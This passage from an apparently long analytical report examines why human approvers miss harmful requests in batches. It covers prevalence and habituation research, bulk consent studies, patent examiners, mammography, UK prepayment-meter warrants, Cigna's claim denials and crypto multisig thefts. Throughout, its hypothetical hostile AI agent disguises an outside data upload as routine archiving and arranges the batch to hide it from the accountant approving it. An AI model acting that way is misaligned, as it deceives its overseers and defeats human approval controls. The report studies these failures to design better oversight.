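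Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. They also found it with simpler material. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid them to keep their standard constant.

If approvers behave like these students, padding a batch with routine requests could make the harmful one easier to notice. An accountant who has seen 79 dull operations might find an odd account name in the eightieth more suspicious than she would have at the start. But the students had already seen dozens of unethical proposals, so they knew what to look for. They could also reject a proposal without consequences, whereas the accountant would hold up someone's work. And the students' judgments changed on borderline proposals, so a similar change in approvers could produce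 more false alarms without catching much more serious harm.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested why the two lines of research disagree. Their 51 participants judged whether dots were blue, once with feedback after each answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people became less likely to call a given dot blue if they got feedback, consistent with the low-prevalence effect, and more likely to if they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others stayed about the same.

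The researchers' explanation is that people track different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a person can only notice that she has been saying "yes" less often, and she may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, she can see her errors, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare, so she becomes more reluctant to say "yes".

The widening doesn't always happen, even without feedback. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with shapes, it appeared only among people who started with the part without feedback. Those who started with feedback stayed reluctant after it stopped. Caruso and colleagues also describe recent studies in which people spotted road hazards or identified cancerous blood cells. In both, people became more reluctant with feedback and showed no reliable shift in either direction without it.

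### What approvers learn about their errors

Most approvers seldom learn of their misses. If the accountant approves the upload, she may never find out that the contracts were sent. She therefore seems to be in the condition without feedback, where people keep the same standard or even tighten it.

But she does hear about her false alarms. A supplier whose payment she refused will phone within days, and the agent stops work as soon as she rejects a step. So nearly every error she learns about is a request she refused but should have approved. If the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues applies here, this should make her more willing to approve, perhaps even more than full feedback would. None of the experiments described here gave people feedback only about false alarms, so this is a guess.

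In two cases, a lack of feedback about misses does not seem to have made people strict enough. Radiologists get little immediate feedback about the cancers they miss, yet those in the hospital study missed far more in the clinic than in the session where cancer was common. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, although people who click quickly may account for some of that drop.

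### From pictures to written requests

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from people looking at images. It is only loosely comparable to approvals in one important respect, because researchers count prevalence per picture, not per object. In Peltier and Becker's high-prevalence condition, half of the displays contained a T, but each display had 24 shapes, so only one shape in 48 was a target. If a whole list of requests corresponds to one picture, 1% prevalence means that one list in 100 contains a harmful line, not that one line in a list of 100 is harmful.

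Padding can then work by giving the accountant more to search and, after years of clean lists, by leading her to expect nothing wrong. The prevalence experiments mainly concern the effect of expectation. They apply more directly to a stream of requests than to a single list, because each request in a stream is a separate decision.

Volunteers in a laboratory also know what they are looking for, whereas an approver has to notice anything that might be wrong, including things nobody has described to her. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white lung nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans, and only four radiologists reported it. An accountant checking amounts and invoice numbers may miss a file operation in the same way.

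Wolfe also describes a well-known problem in radiology, where finding one abnormality makes people more likely to miss another. Only some of these misses happen because people stop searching after a success, though researchers once thought that was the whole explanation. If the accountant has just caught a duplicate payment, she has good reason to read the rest of the list as carefully as if she had found nothing.

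Reading a request also takes more work than recognising an object. People usually recognise a hammer when they look straight at it, but to judge the line "archive supplier documents" they have to think about which documents and where they are going. If people skim because harmful requests are rare, their sensitivity could fall along with their willingness to refuse.

Studies of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails that look legitimate, come closest to testing whether people miss a rare harmful request among routine ones. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails with sensitive personal information in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. The security company Kaspersky points out that the sample was small, with only 33 students. At 1%, each student received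 only three attacks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. The same could happen to the accountant if her company added a filter that caught most harmful requests before she saw them. The filter might still be worth having, since she would face fewer harmful requests, but the company couldn't count on her catching the same share as before. Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether an attacker could create this effect on purpose, which is the idea behind deliberate padding.

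In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found that, unlike in the image studies, people became less able to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones when phishing was rare. If this holds for approvals, telling the accountant to be stricter won't be enough, because she would refuse more harmless requests without getting better at telling them from harmful ones.

That result is tentative, partly because participants detected phishing at close to chance level in all three experiments. The task may have been too hard to show what skilled readers do. The prevalence experiment in *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy* also had only 54 participants. The participants were overconfident, like the programmers who rated their faulty code highly.

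Sarno and Neider found that the number of emails affects accuracy separately from the share that are phishing. In their last experiment, people with more emails to sort classified them less accurately, even when half were phishing. A long batch of requests may therefore cause an approver to miss a harmful one even when they expect to find one.

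## Requests that look alike and consent given in bulk

An approver can also miss harmful requests that are fairly common, because routine requests tend to look the same, the approver has already seen hundreds, and each one gets a few seconds. Most of the research on these problems is about security warnings, terms of service and patent offices, so applying it to an accountant reviewing a list of an agent's operations takes some care.

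### Repetition

People start paying less attention to a warning after seeing it once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. In the same study, people habituated less to a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time.

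Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, repeated the scans over a working week with 15 people. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others changed between showings, appearing with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. People's eyes came to rest on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. The decline was slower for the warnings that changed. Attention partly recovered overnight, but the scans showed no significant recovery by the last day.

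People who look less at a warning don't necessarily make worse decisions, because they can recognise it at a glance and still obey it. So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and were warned in the instructions that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

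At the start, students in both groups refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, compared with 76% for the 47 students whose warnings kept changing.

The low-prevalence effect can't explain this decline, because about 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The students also knew exactly what to look for. The experiment therefore helps separate the effect of repetition from the effect of rarity, which the studies of AI agents described earlier mostly can't do.

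The study shows less clearly why repetition mattered. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Students who refused an app also had to find another, which probably got more annoying by the third week. Both factors affected both groups, so they don't explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups, but they could explain some of the fall from 87% to 76% among students whose warnings changed.

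According to the paper's statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by only about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same, and by about 1.2% if they changed. But each student saw about 71 warnings, so the reductions added up. The accountant's 100 operations would take her past that number in one sitting. It is hard to say whether she would habituate faster than the students, because they had a night's rest after every five warnings or so. A break of at least a day roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse, although that estimate is very imprecise.

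Changing the look of every prompt slows habituation but doesn't stop it. The software can do this without identifying which requests are dangerous. In a list, though, the changes make requests harder to compare, since the accountant can compare forty payments quickly only when the amounts are all in the same column.

### Sameness

Habituation to one message can carry over to a similar-looking one that the person has never seen, which psychologists call generalisation. The upload may be the first the accountant has been asked to approve, but it appears on the same kind of line as thousands of harmless file operations, so the accountant may already be habituated to it.

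Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small message showed their score and they had to click "continue". After one picture, a security prompt appeared in place of the score. Some people got it after the first picture, before any score messages, and others got it after dismissing 14 of them. The study used four different prompts, two of which looked much like the score message.

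The paper reports the results as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Security prompt | Looks like the score message | Clicked through at the start | Clicked through after 14 score messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |

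Fourteen harmless messages made people much more likely to accept the location request, which they had never seen before. To check whether people were getting tired, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security prompt. People who saw the duck late responded about as quickly as those who saw it at the start, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence that similarity is responsible is weaker than the table suggests. Each percentage comes from about 60 people. The rise for the browser extension is significant only on a one-sided test, and its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. So few people saved the program file in either position that the experiment could easily have missed a real change. The prompts also differed in what they asked for. A request to save a program is strange to get while sorting pictures of Batman,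 and people may have refused it for that reason, regardless of how the prompt looked.

A later paper by the same name, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It again finds that habituation carries over from ordinary notifications to security warnings, and that a different appearance or way of responding reduces the problem. It also argues that the carry-over is unconscious, so it can happen even to people who know that warnings and notifications differ. If that's right, training the accountant to recognise dangerous requests won't be enough when those requests look like all the others.

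The accountant's situation may be closest to a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise in their review of earlier work. People dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. The frame of the box stayed the same and only the words changed, and the upload differs from the line above it in the same way.

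People can also bring the habit with them from other software. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychologists had generally found that politeness helps. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to click "accept" when a dialog looks like one, and that the polite versions no longer did.

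The experiment didn't measure how many licence agreements each person had seen before, so the part about training is a guess. Accepting wasn't necessarily a mistake either, since nothing harmful was hidden in the dialog. But the experiment does suggest that a company can make its approval screen worse by copying the layout of a form that people already ignore.

Making dangerous requests look different requires software that can identify them. A program can identify the upload by checking whether the destination belongs to the company. It would be a mistake to let the agent decide which requests should look different, or to rely on its description of each one. A hostile agent would describe the upload as archiving, and the accountant would see another archive request.

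### One click for a whole document

Terms of service are a batch in the sense used here, because one click accepts dozens of clauses. They are also a convenient place to test whether people notice a terrible clause in a dull document.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. One clause in its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Another let the company share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The terms would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but students spent 51 seconds on average, and half spent 14 seconds or less. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses. UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, reports that nine students mentioned the child clause and 11 raised concerns about data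 sharing.

In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who say in surveys that they care about privacy and read policies more than younger people do. This time, the terms required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery themselves. Four people mentioned the kidney clause, and 417 (83.4%) accepted the terms. The median reading time was 32 seconds, enough to read about 130 of the 4,741 words.

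In both experiments, the researchers asked participants an open question about any concerns and counted those who mentioned the clause, rather than asking directly whether they had seen it. Someone who saw the kidney clause but took it for a joke might have written nothing, so the share who noticed it is probably a little higher than 0.8%. It can't be very high, though, because the reading times were so short.

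At most four of the 83 older adults who refused can have mentioned the kidney, and as a group they spent no longer on the terms, on average, than the people who accepted. Most seem to have refused because they were generally reluctant to sign up, not because they found anything wrong. In signal detection terms, they had a stricter criterion but no better sensitivity. Undergraduates who refused had read the terms for about 90 seconds longer than those who accepted, so some of them may have found something. A company whose approvers refused 17% of batches could be wrong to conclude that they were reading carefully.

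These findings may be weak evidence about approvers, because people who join a social network can't strike out a clause and nobody pays them to read. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* makes the same point about software licences. Anyone who clicks "Don't Accept" can't use the software, so reading the licence is a waste of time if you will accept anyway. The participants in the NameDrop experiments also believed they were evaluating a new site and could delete their accounts afterwards.

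The accountant is paid to read the list, and her refusal has consequences. But if she can only accept or reject the whole list, her position is rather like theirs, and she already expects to approve it when she opens it.

Phone apps used to ask for consent in the same way. Android once listed every permission an app requested, and the user had to accept them all or not install the app. Felt and colleagues studied these lists in 2012 and found that few users paid attention to them or understood them, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes in its review of earlier research. Timing was part of the problem. Someone about to install an app has already decided they want it, and can't yet tell why a torch app might need their contacts.

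These studies show that people read very little of what they accept in bulk, but not whether they would have read more if each clause had its own button. Testing that requires varying the number of decisions while keeping the content the same.

*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) comes closest to testing consent given in bulk. It reports field experiments in which 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site saw different versions of a cookie notice, without knowing they were being studied. More of them accepted tracking when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when they chose by category or by company, so bundling the decisions changed what people agreed to.

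Effort could also explain the difference, alongside more careful thought. If every box starts empty, a visitor who wants to accept everything has to tick them all, while one who can't be bothered ends up accepting less. In the bundled version, the visitor who can't be bothered ends up consenting. The same applies to approvals. If the accountant has to act on each operation before it can run, the ones she skips stay blocked. That would protect the company from an upload she never looked at, but it would also leave a lot of suppliers unpaid. A stream of prompts with a big "allow" button doesn't offer this protection, because the quickest way through it is to allow everything.

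People may not remember that they consented. In the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues describe a survey of 369 people they had identified in datasets of personal information for sale. Of those surveyed, 99% did not remember agreeing to the sale, as the industry says they had, and 94% opposed it. Some may never have seen a request, and people who objected may have been more likely to answer the survey email. Still, the result suggests that a log full of approvals is poor evidence that anyone knew what they were approving.

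### Time for each decision

The NameDrop participants chose to read quickly, so their reading times can't show what happens when an approver has too little time. Careless people may read fast and also miss things for other reasons. A workplace where somebody else sets the time makes it easier to separate the effect of time pressure from that of carelessness.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found one in the US patent office, which they studied in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* A patent examiner is an approver, much like the accountant. She receives a stream of mostly unremarkable applications and has to decide whether each one describes something new. The office gives her a set amount of time for each application and reduces it when she is promoted.

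Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through a series of promotions rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because the people who get promoted may have been more lenient all along. An examiner who is lenient by temperament is lenient both before and after a promotion, so temperament doesn't affect the comparison. Examiners also gain experience, but gradually, while their time allowance falls on the day of the promotion.

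After promotion, patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners were letting through applications they would have rejected with more time, rather than correcting for having been too strict before.

Promotion can also change other things, such as how closely anyone supervises the examiner, so time may not explain the whole effect. Patent examiners also spend hours on a decision, while the accountant spends seconds, so we can't use the size of the effect to estimate hers. The reason for the effect probably still applies. Rejecting an application takes more work than granting it, because the examiner has to find an earlier invention that resembles it and write down the grounds. An approver who runs out of time will tend to choose whichever answer is quicker to give, and on most approval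 screens that is "approve".

More time doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four approval screens. People took longest with the full chronological log, a median of 39 seconds per request, but they did no better than people who saw the same facts with the combined effect stated, and may have done worse. Both screens were also more demanding than the short prompt, scoring about 44 on a standard workload scale compared with 27.

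An employer that gives the accountant ten minutes to approve or reject 100 operations limits her to an average of six seconds on each, even if its approval policy requires careful review.

### When reading in batches helps

The best evidence that batching can help comes from radiologists who read breast screening images. Almost all of the women screened are healthy, the images look broadly similar, and a radiologist may read dozens in one sitting. From the account given so far, we would expect radiologists to perform poorly under these conditions.

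*The Use of Batch Reading to Improve the Performance of Screening Mammography* (Burnside et al., 2005) compared mammograms that radiologists read together in an uninterrupted session with mammograms read in between other work. In the batch sessions, radiologists called back fewer women for further tests, with no sign that they found fewer cancers. For someone reviewing approval requests, the equivalent would be fewer false alarms with no apparent increase in missed harmful actions.

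The evidence is better on false alarms than on missed cancers. Only a few women in every thousand screened have cancer, so a study of this size includes few cancers and might not detect a moderate change in how many the radiologists found. Batch sessions also group similar images and remove interruptions, and either could have helped.

A much larger trial, covering more than a million women, looked at what happens within a batch. In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. If both work through a batch in the same order, and their attention fades as they go, both will be at their worst for the same women. To try to prevent this, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through the images in the opposite order for a random half of the batches (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms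 on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*).

Reversing the order for one of the readers made no detectable difference to the proportion of cancers they found or the proportion of women they called back. If readers became much worse towards the end of a batch, they should have found more cancers with the order reversed for one of them, so any such decline was probably small. This is good evidence against the idea that attention always collapses in a long run of similar items.

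The trial shows that the order didn't matter much. Because everyone in it worked in batches, it can't show whether batches are better or worse than reading one case at a time.

The mammography research also uses the word "batch" differently. A radiologist reads the images in one session but makes a separate decision about each woman, which in this report's terms is a stream scheduled for a convenient time. The studies therefore support setting aside a quiet hour for approvals, but they are not evidence for an "Approve all" button, which replaces the separate decisions with a single one.

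The radiologists' task differs from the accountant's in other ways that matter at least as much. The radiologists have years of training in one kind of image and ask the same question every time. The accountant moves from a file name to a payment to a storage account, each of which could be harmful in a different way. She could make her task more like theirs by reviewing the forty payments as one group and the sixty file operations as another, with a specific question for each group, such as whether any file is leaving the company.

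The biggest difference is that a hostile agent is trying to deceive the person approving its requests, while nobody is trying to deceive the radiologist. The agent can label the upload as something harmless and choose the other requests in the batch to draw attention away from it. Reversing or shuffling the order would at least take away its control over where the upload appears. But the English trial doesn't show how much that would help, since no one had arranged the original order to cause a miss.

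## Recorded cases of bulk sign-off

Routine approvals have gone wrong in English and Welsh courts, at an American health insurer and at several cryptocurrency businesses. The magistrates and the insurer's doctors had very long lists to sign off, and no attacker was involved. At the cryptocurrency businesses, thieves got trusted people to sign something harmful that looked like everyday work.

People tend to call all of this rubber-stamping, but the cases mix three different failures. The accountant from the earlier sections could approve the upload in any of these ways:

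- She doesn't look. She clicks "Approve all" without reading the line.
- The screen doesn't show the true action. The line says "archive supplier documents" and leaves out the outside account, or malware on her computer displays a harmless rename in its place.
- Everyone relies on the same screen. The company requires a second signature, but her colleague sees the same misleading line and signs too.

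Smaller batches could help when people approve lines without looking, because they leave more time for each line. They don't help an accountant who reads a false line carefully, or the colleague who reads it after her, because inattention isn't the problem in those cases.

### Warrants for prepayment meters

A prepayment meter supplies gas or electricity only while it has credit. If a customer in debt won't let the energy company in to fit one, the company can ask a magistrate for a warrant to enter the home. A prepayment meter can be dangerous for some households, such as one where somebody depends on powered medical equipment, because the supply can stop when the credit runs out.

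Until 2019, magistrates considered a few of these warrants at a time. Robin Cantrill-Fenwick, a former magistrate, described the hearings to MPs in the House of Commons' *Prepayment meters* (2023). The energy company's agent testified in court under oath. The magistrates had each application in front of them and worked through a checklist, which included whether young children, very elderly people or people with disabilities lived at the address. They could ask how often the company had tried to reach the customer. Sometimes the agent had to go away and check, and sometimes the magistrates refused the application.

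In September 2019, the courts moved to a bulk process, and the magistrates got a spreadsheet instead. Cantrill-Fenwick's lists had 50 to 100 rows, and he later learned that some courts handled up to 1,000. Each row gave part of an address, a name if the company had one and, as far as he remembers, the amount owed. The agent now joined by telephone, read out a largely standard declaration that the company had done what was required, and named any applications it was withdrawing.

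In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023), a record of questions to ministers, the MP Rachael Maskell says that one court signed off 496 cases in 3 minutes and 51 seconds, which is about half a second per home. The BBC's *Courts waved through warrants to forcefit prepayment meters* cites evidence from pilots that a hearing would deal with a spreadsheet of 100 to 1,000 cases in "a maximum of 15 minutes".

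Magistrates refused 1,824 of 278,966 applications in 2019, or about one in 150. In 2022 they refused 56 of 367,140, or about one in 6,600. At the 2019 rate, they would have refused about 2,400.

The main problem was how little the magistrates could see and ask, rather than the speed of their half-second decisions. The spreadsheet didn't show who lived at each address, so a magistrate who read every row slowly would have had little more to go on. Cantrill-Fenwick told MPs that if he had asked to pick out a row and question it, his colleagues would have treated the request as irregular and turned it down. The same limits would have applied to a list of five such rows as to a list of 500.

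Magistrates also had little legal room to refuse. Suppliers didn't have to show that a warrant was their last resort, according to the Ministry of Justice's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*. In internal guidance from January 2023, magistrates were told that refusing would normally be "irrational" once the applicant had proved the grounds on oath. The guidance, which was leaked to the BBC, also described the earlier checks as disproportionate because companies were now fitting meters rather than cutting people off.

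The long lists, missing information and telephone hearings all began at the same time, so we can't tell from the fall in refusals how much each one mattered. Better applications could also have reduced refusals, but two executives of debt-collection firms, which applied for warrants on the energy companies' behalf, told MPs that the bulk process hadn't changed the checks they made before applying. They had an interest in presenting those checks as thorough, but no obvious reason to hide an improvement.

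#### What got through

*Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026), by the energy regulator Ofgem, gives the best measure of the harm. It describes an audit in which the accounting firm PwC randomly sampled 383 of 202,617 British Gas customer cases over five years. In 40 of them (10.4%), the customer got or kept a prepayment meter when it wasn't safe and reasonably practicable. If the sample is representative, as Ofgem thinks it reasonably is, the same was true in about 21,000 of all the cases.

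In 23 of the 383 cases, British Gas went ahead with a warrant despite signs of risk that it had not properly assessed. The company had information in its own accounts that should have slowed it down, but a magistrate using the bulk process depended on the company's agent to volunteer that information.

These figures aren't error rates for magistrates, because the 202,617 cases include customers whom British Gas switched to prepayment remotely and others for whom it obtained a warrant but never used it. Still, the auditors judged about one case in ten unsafe, while magistrates refused fewer than one application in 100 even in 2019. Magistrates probably missed many unsafe cases in the older hearings too, so returning to those hearings would not have solved the whole problem.

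A later check stopped some of the harm. Les Johnston, who runs the debt-collection firm Richburns, told the House of Commons committees that his agents abandoned almost half of their warrants, about a quarter of those because they found a vulnerable person at the door. That would be roughly one warrant in eight. He admitted that the quarter was a round number, and earlier in the hearing he had seemed to apply it to all warrants. His figures also make his own agents look good, though the firm earned nothing from a warrant it didn't carry out. If they are even roughly right, agents at the door found many vulnerable people whom the court could not have identified from a spreadsheet.

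#### What the courts changed

On 6 February 2023, a senior judge ordered the courts to stop hearing applications to install prepayment meters. Local Government Lawyer reported that the order did not cover commercial premises or cases of suspected theft, tampering or danger. *Directions from the Senior Presiding Judge and Chief Magistrate* (Edis, 2024) allowed the hearings to resume in March 2024 under new rules.

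The new rules still allow batches but change what they contain and what the magistrate must examine. Companies submit separate files for separate purposes, so requests to fit a meter are no longer mixed with requests to investigate theft. Unusual applications, such as one to disconnect a home, always get an individual hearing. For the rest, the agent gives the evidence common to all the cases once, and the magistrate then asks detailed questions about a sample. The recommended sample is five applications for a list of under 100 and ten for a longer one. If the answers are satisfactory, the magistrate can grant the remaining applications together.

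For a prepayment meter, the questions cover how often the supplier tried to make contact (usually at least ten times), what happened on a compulsory welfare visit, and whether the supplier knows of anyone vulnerable in the home. The magistrate has to look at a sample, and the answers provide information that the old spreadsheet lacked, but those answers still come from the agent who wants the warrant.

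A reporter saw the new system at work in Uxbridge in November 2024, according to Nation.Cymru's *Government and judge back secretive courts for warrants to break into homes* (2026). A debt agency wanted warrants for more than 100 properties. The magistrate chose ten to examine, and two of them did not meet the requirements for warning the occupier. The agency withdrew those two. The magistrate then picked two others, which passed, and approved the whole batch.

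Two failures in ten should have cast doubt on the 90 or so applications that nobody had examined. The magistrate replaced the bad cases and carried on, which removed two errors but ignored what they implied about the rest. A larger sample doesn't solve this if the response to a failure stays the same. *Commons Committee asked to take urgent evidence on forced PPMs*, a statement by the campaign group End Fuel Poverty Coalition, cites media reports of a magistrate in Berkshire who examined 20 applications in detail and granted all 124.

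The Chief Magistrate has since reviewed the system and defended it. Nation.Cymru quotes his argument that courts rule on the material put before them and "do not independently verify information". That may be a fair description of a court's role, but it also means that the court's approval gives no assurance that the company's information is true, so somebody else has to check it.

In May 2026, Ofgem announced that British Gas had accepted that it fell short and had agreed to compensate customers and pay £20 million into a redress fund. The company had already improved how it identifies vulnerable people. An external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 had warned its managers about some of the failings, but in Ofgem's view they took sufficient action only after the investigation began.

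### Claim denials at Cigna

At the insurer Cigna, a computer program proposed denying claims, and doctors approved the denials. The harmful item in this case is the denial of a claim that the insurance should have covered.

ProPublica described Cigna's PxDx system in March 2023. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

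According to internal spreadsheets reported by ProPublica, the doctors refused 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined.

| Decisions | Number | Total time | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants in one court | 496 | 3 min 51 s | 0.5 s |
| Warrants on one of the longest lists | 1,000 | At most 15 min | At most 0.9 s |
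| Cigna denials, one doctor's description | 50 | 10 s | 0.2 s |
| Cigna denials, internal spreadsheets | 300,000 | 100 hours | 1.2 s |

If the spreadsheets are right, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each medical claim. No one can review a claim that quickly, so this would be the clearest recorded case of approvers who didn't look. A doctor may have spent minutes on a few claims, but that would leave even less time for the rest.

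The individual doctors weren't necessarily careless. The process gave them a batch of flagged claims without the patients' files, and a doctor can't judge even one claim without the file. Cutting the batch from 50 claims to one would have helped little unless Cigna had also shown them the file and given them time to read it.

The speed of the denials also doesn't show how many were wrong. If the algorithm's rules were good, most could have been right even though nobody checked them. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the congressional committee that looked into the system, pointed out that about 80% of certain refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned. She argued that if Cigna's claim denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. But people tend to appeal when they have a good case, so a reversal rate based on appeals would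 overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. A random sample like the one PwC took at British Gas would be much better evidence.

Cigna called the reporting "riddled with factual errors" (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Becker's Payer Issues). State and federal regulators began looking into the system. Patients sued in a federal court in California and, according to Healthcare Dive, alleged that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patient files. That matches what the former employees said, but the lawsuit relies on the same investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

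### Thefts that relied on a routine signature

Cryptocurrency businesses often keep their money in a multisignature wallet, which releases it only after a set number of people have signed the transaction. If an attacker fools one signer, the next should stop the attack. The signers also decide on each transaction separately, so they have no long list to skim.

#### Radiant Capital

Radiant Capital, a lending platform, lost more than $50 million on 16 October 2024. Its developers thought they were signing routine changes to emissions, the rewards that such platforms pay users. Attackers had infected three developers' devices with malware, and the transactions on their screens looked legitimate, according to CryptoPotato's *Radiant Capital Releases Post-Mortem Analysis of $50M Attack*.

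Radiant's post-mortem reports that the team simulated and reviewed each transaction at every stage of signing. The three developers who signed were long-standing contributors who worked in different places and kept their keys on hardware wallets, which are small separate devices for storing keys. The Record notes that several outside experts at first thought the thief had obtained the private keys, in which case the approval step would hardly have mattered. According to Radiant, however, the developers gave the signatures themselves.

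The company behind Safe{Wallet}, the software Radiant used to prepare transactions, told CryptoSlate that its interface had worked properly and that the theft "stemmed from a blind signing error". Blind signing means approving a transaction without being able to read what it will do. Both accounts can be true, since malware on a developer's computer can falsify the display even if the wallet software is sound. Safe puts more of the blame on the signers, but concentrating harder doesn't help people who are signing blind, because they still lack a readable and trustworthy description of the action.

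Radiant afterwards created new wallet addresses on a clean device, reduced the number of signers to seven and required four of them to approve. An attacker now has to deceive four people, which makes the attack harder if each signer checks the transaction in a different way, but much less so if all four trust the same kind of display.

#### Bybit

The February 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that requiring a second signature can fail when the signers rely on the same display. NCC Group, a security company, found that the signers' screens showed a harmless transaction while they signed a different one. It also found that the remaining signers were sent the details of the harmless transaction, so comparing screens with a colleague would not have revealed the switch.

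A company usually adds signers hoping that their errors are independent. Suppose each of three signers has a 10% chance of missing a harmful transaction. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. If the same false display deceives all three, they all miss it, and the second and third signatures increase confidence without reducing the risk.

#### Drift Protocol

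Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, reported losing $295 million in a theft on 1 April 2026. Drift (2026) attributes the theft to a group affiliated with North Korea, based on evidence from the security firm Mandiant. Critical changes to the platform required signatures from two of the five members of its Security Council. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the attackers manipulated two members into unwittingly signing transactions that handed over administrative control.

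An ordinary Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after signing. These transactions used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so the attackers could collect the approvals and use them later. Such an approval stays in force like an "always allow" rule, but the attackers could choose only when to submit the transaction, because its contents were fixed at signing.

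It's less clear which failure deceived Drift's signers than which deceived Radiant's. "Unwittingly" could mean that they didn't read the transaction, that they read it and couldn't tell what it did, or that the display was false. In an article carried by index.vn, Michael Pearl of Cyvers argues that the number of signers wasn't the core problem at Drift or Bybit, because at both companies people approved transactions they didn't understand. Cyvers sells blockchain security, but his point holds for Bybit at least, where nobody could have understood the transaction from the screen.

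Drift's announced changes cover all of these possibilities. Signers must use devices reserved for signing, and somebody must verify a transaction's content outside the main signing screen before anyone signs. That separate check is the change most likely to have mattered at Bybit. Drift has also banned durable nonces for its signers and will let as few people as possible know who the signers are, which should make the signers harder to manipulate.

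Drift will also impose a delay between the approval of any critical administrative change and its execution, and send real-time alerts about unusual proposals. The delay gives other people time to find and undo a mistaken approval, though the signer may still be inattentive and the screen may still be misleading. For the accountant, the equivalent would be an hour's wait before any files left the company, with a message to the security team naming the destination. The delay helps little if nobody reads the alert, or if the alert takes its description from the same compromised software.

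*Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports a proposal to remove durable nonces from the Solana network, with deactivation planned for 2027. Exchanges and firms that hold cryptocurrency for others would then have to rethink how they sign transactions offline. Offline signing protects the keys by keeping them away from computers that an attacker could reach, and it often takes longer than 90 seconds.

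## Splitting a harmful act into acceptable requests

In each of the cases above, somebody approved a request they should have refused. When a harmful act is split up, the approver can apply the rules correctly to every request and still allow the harm, because the harm comes from the requests in combination.

### Salami tactics

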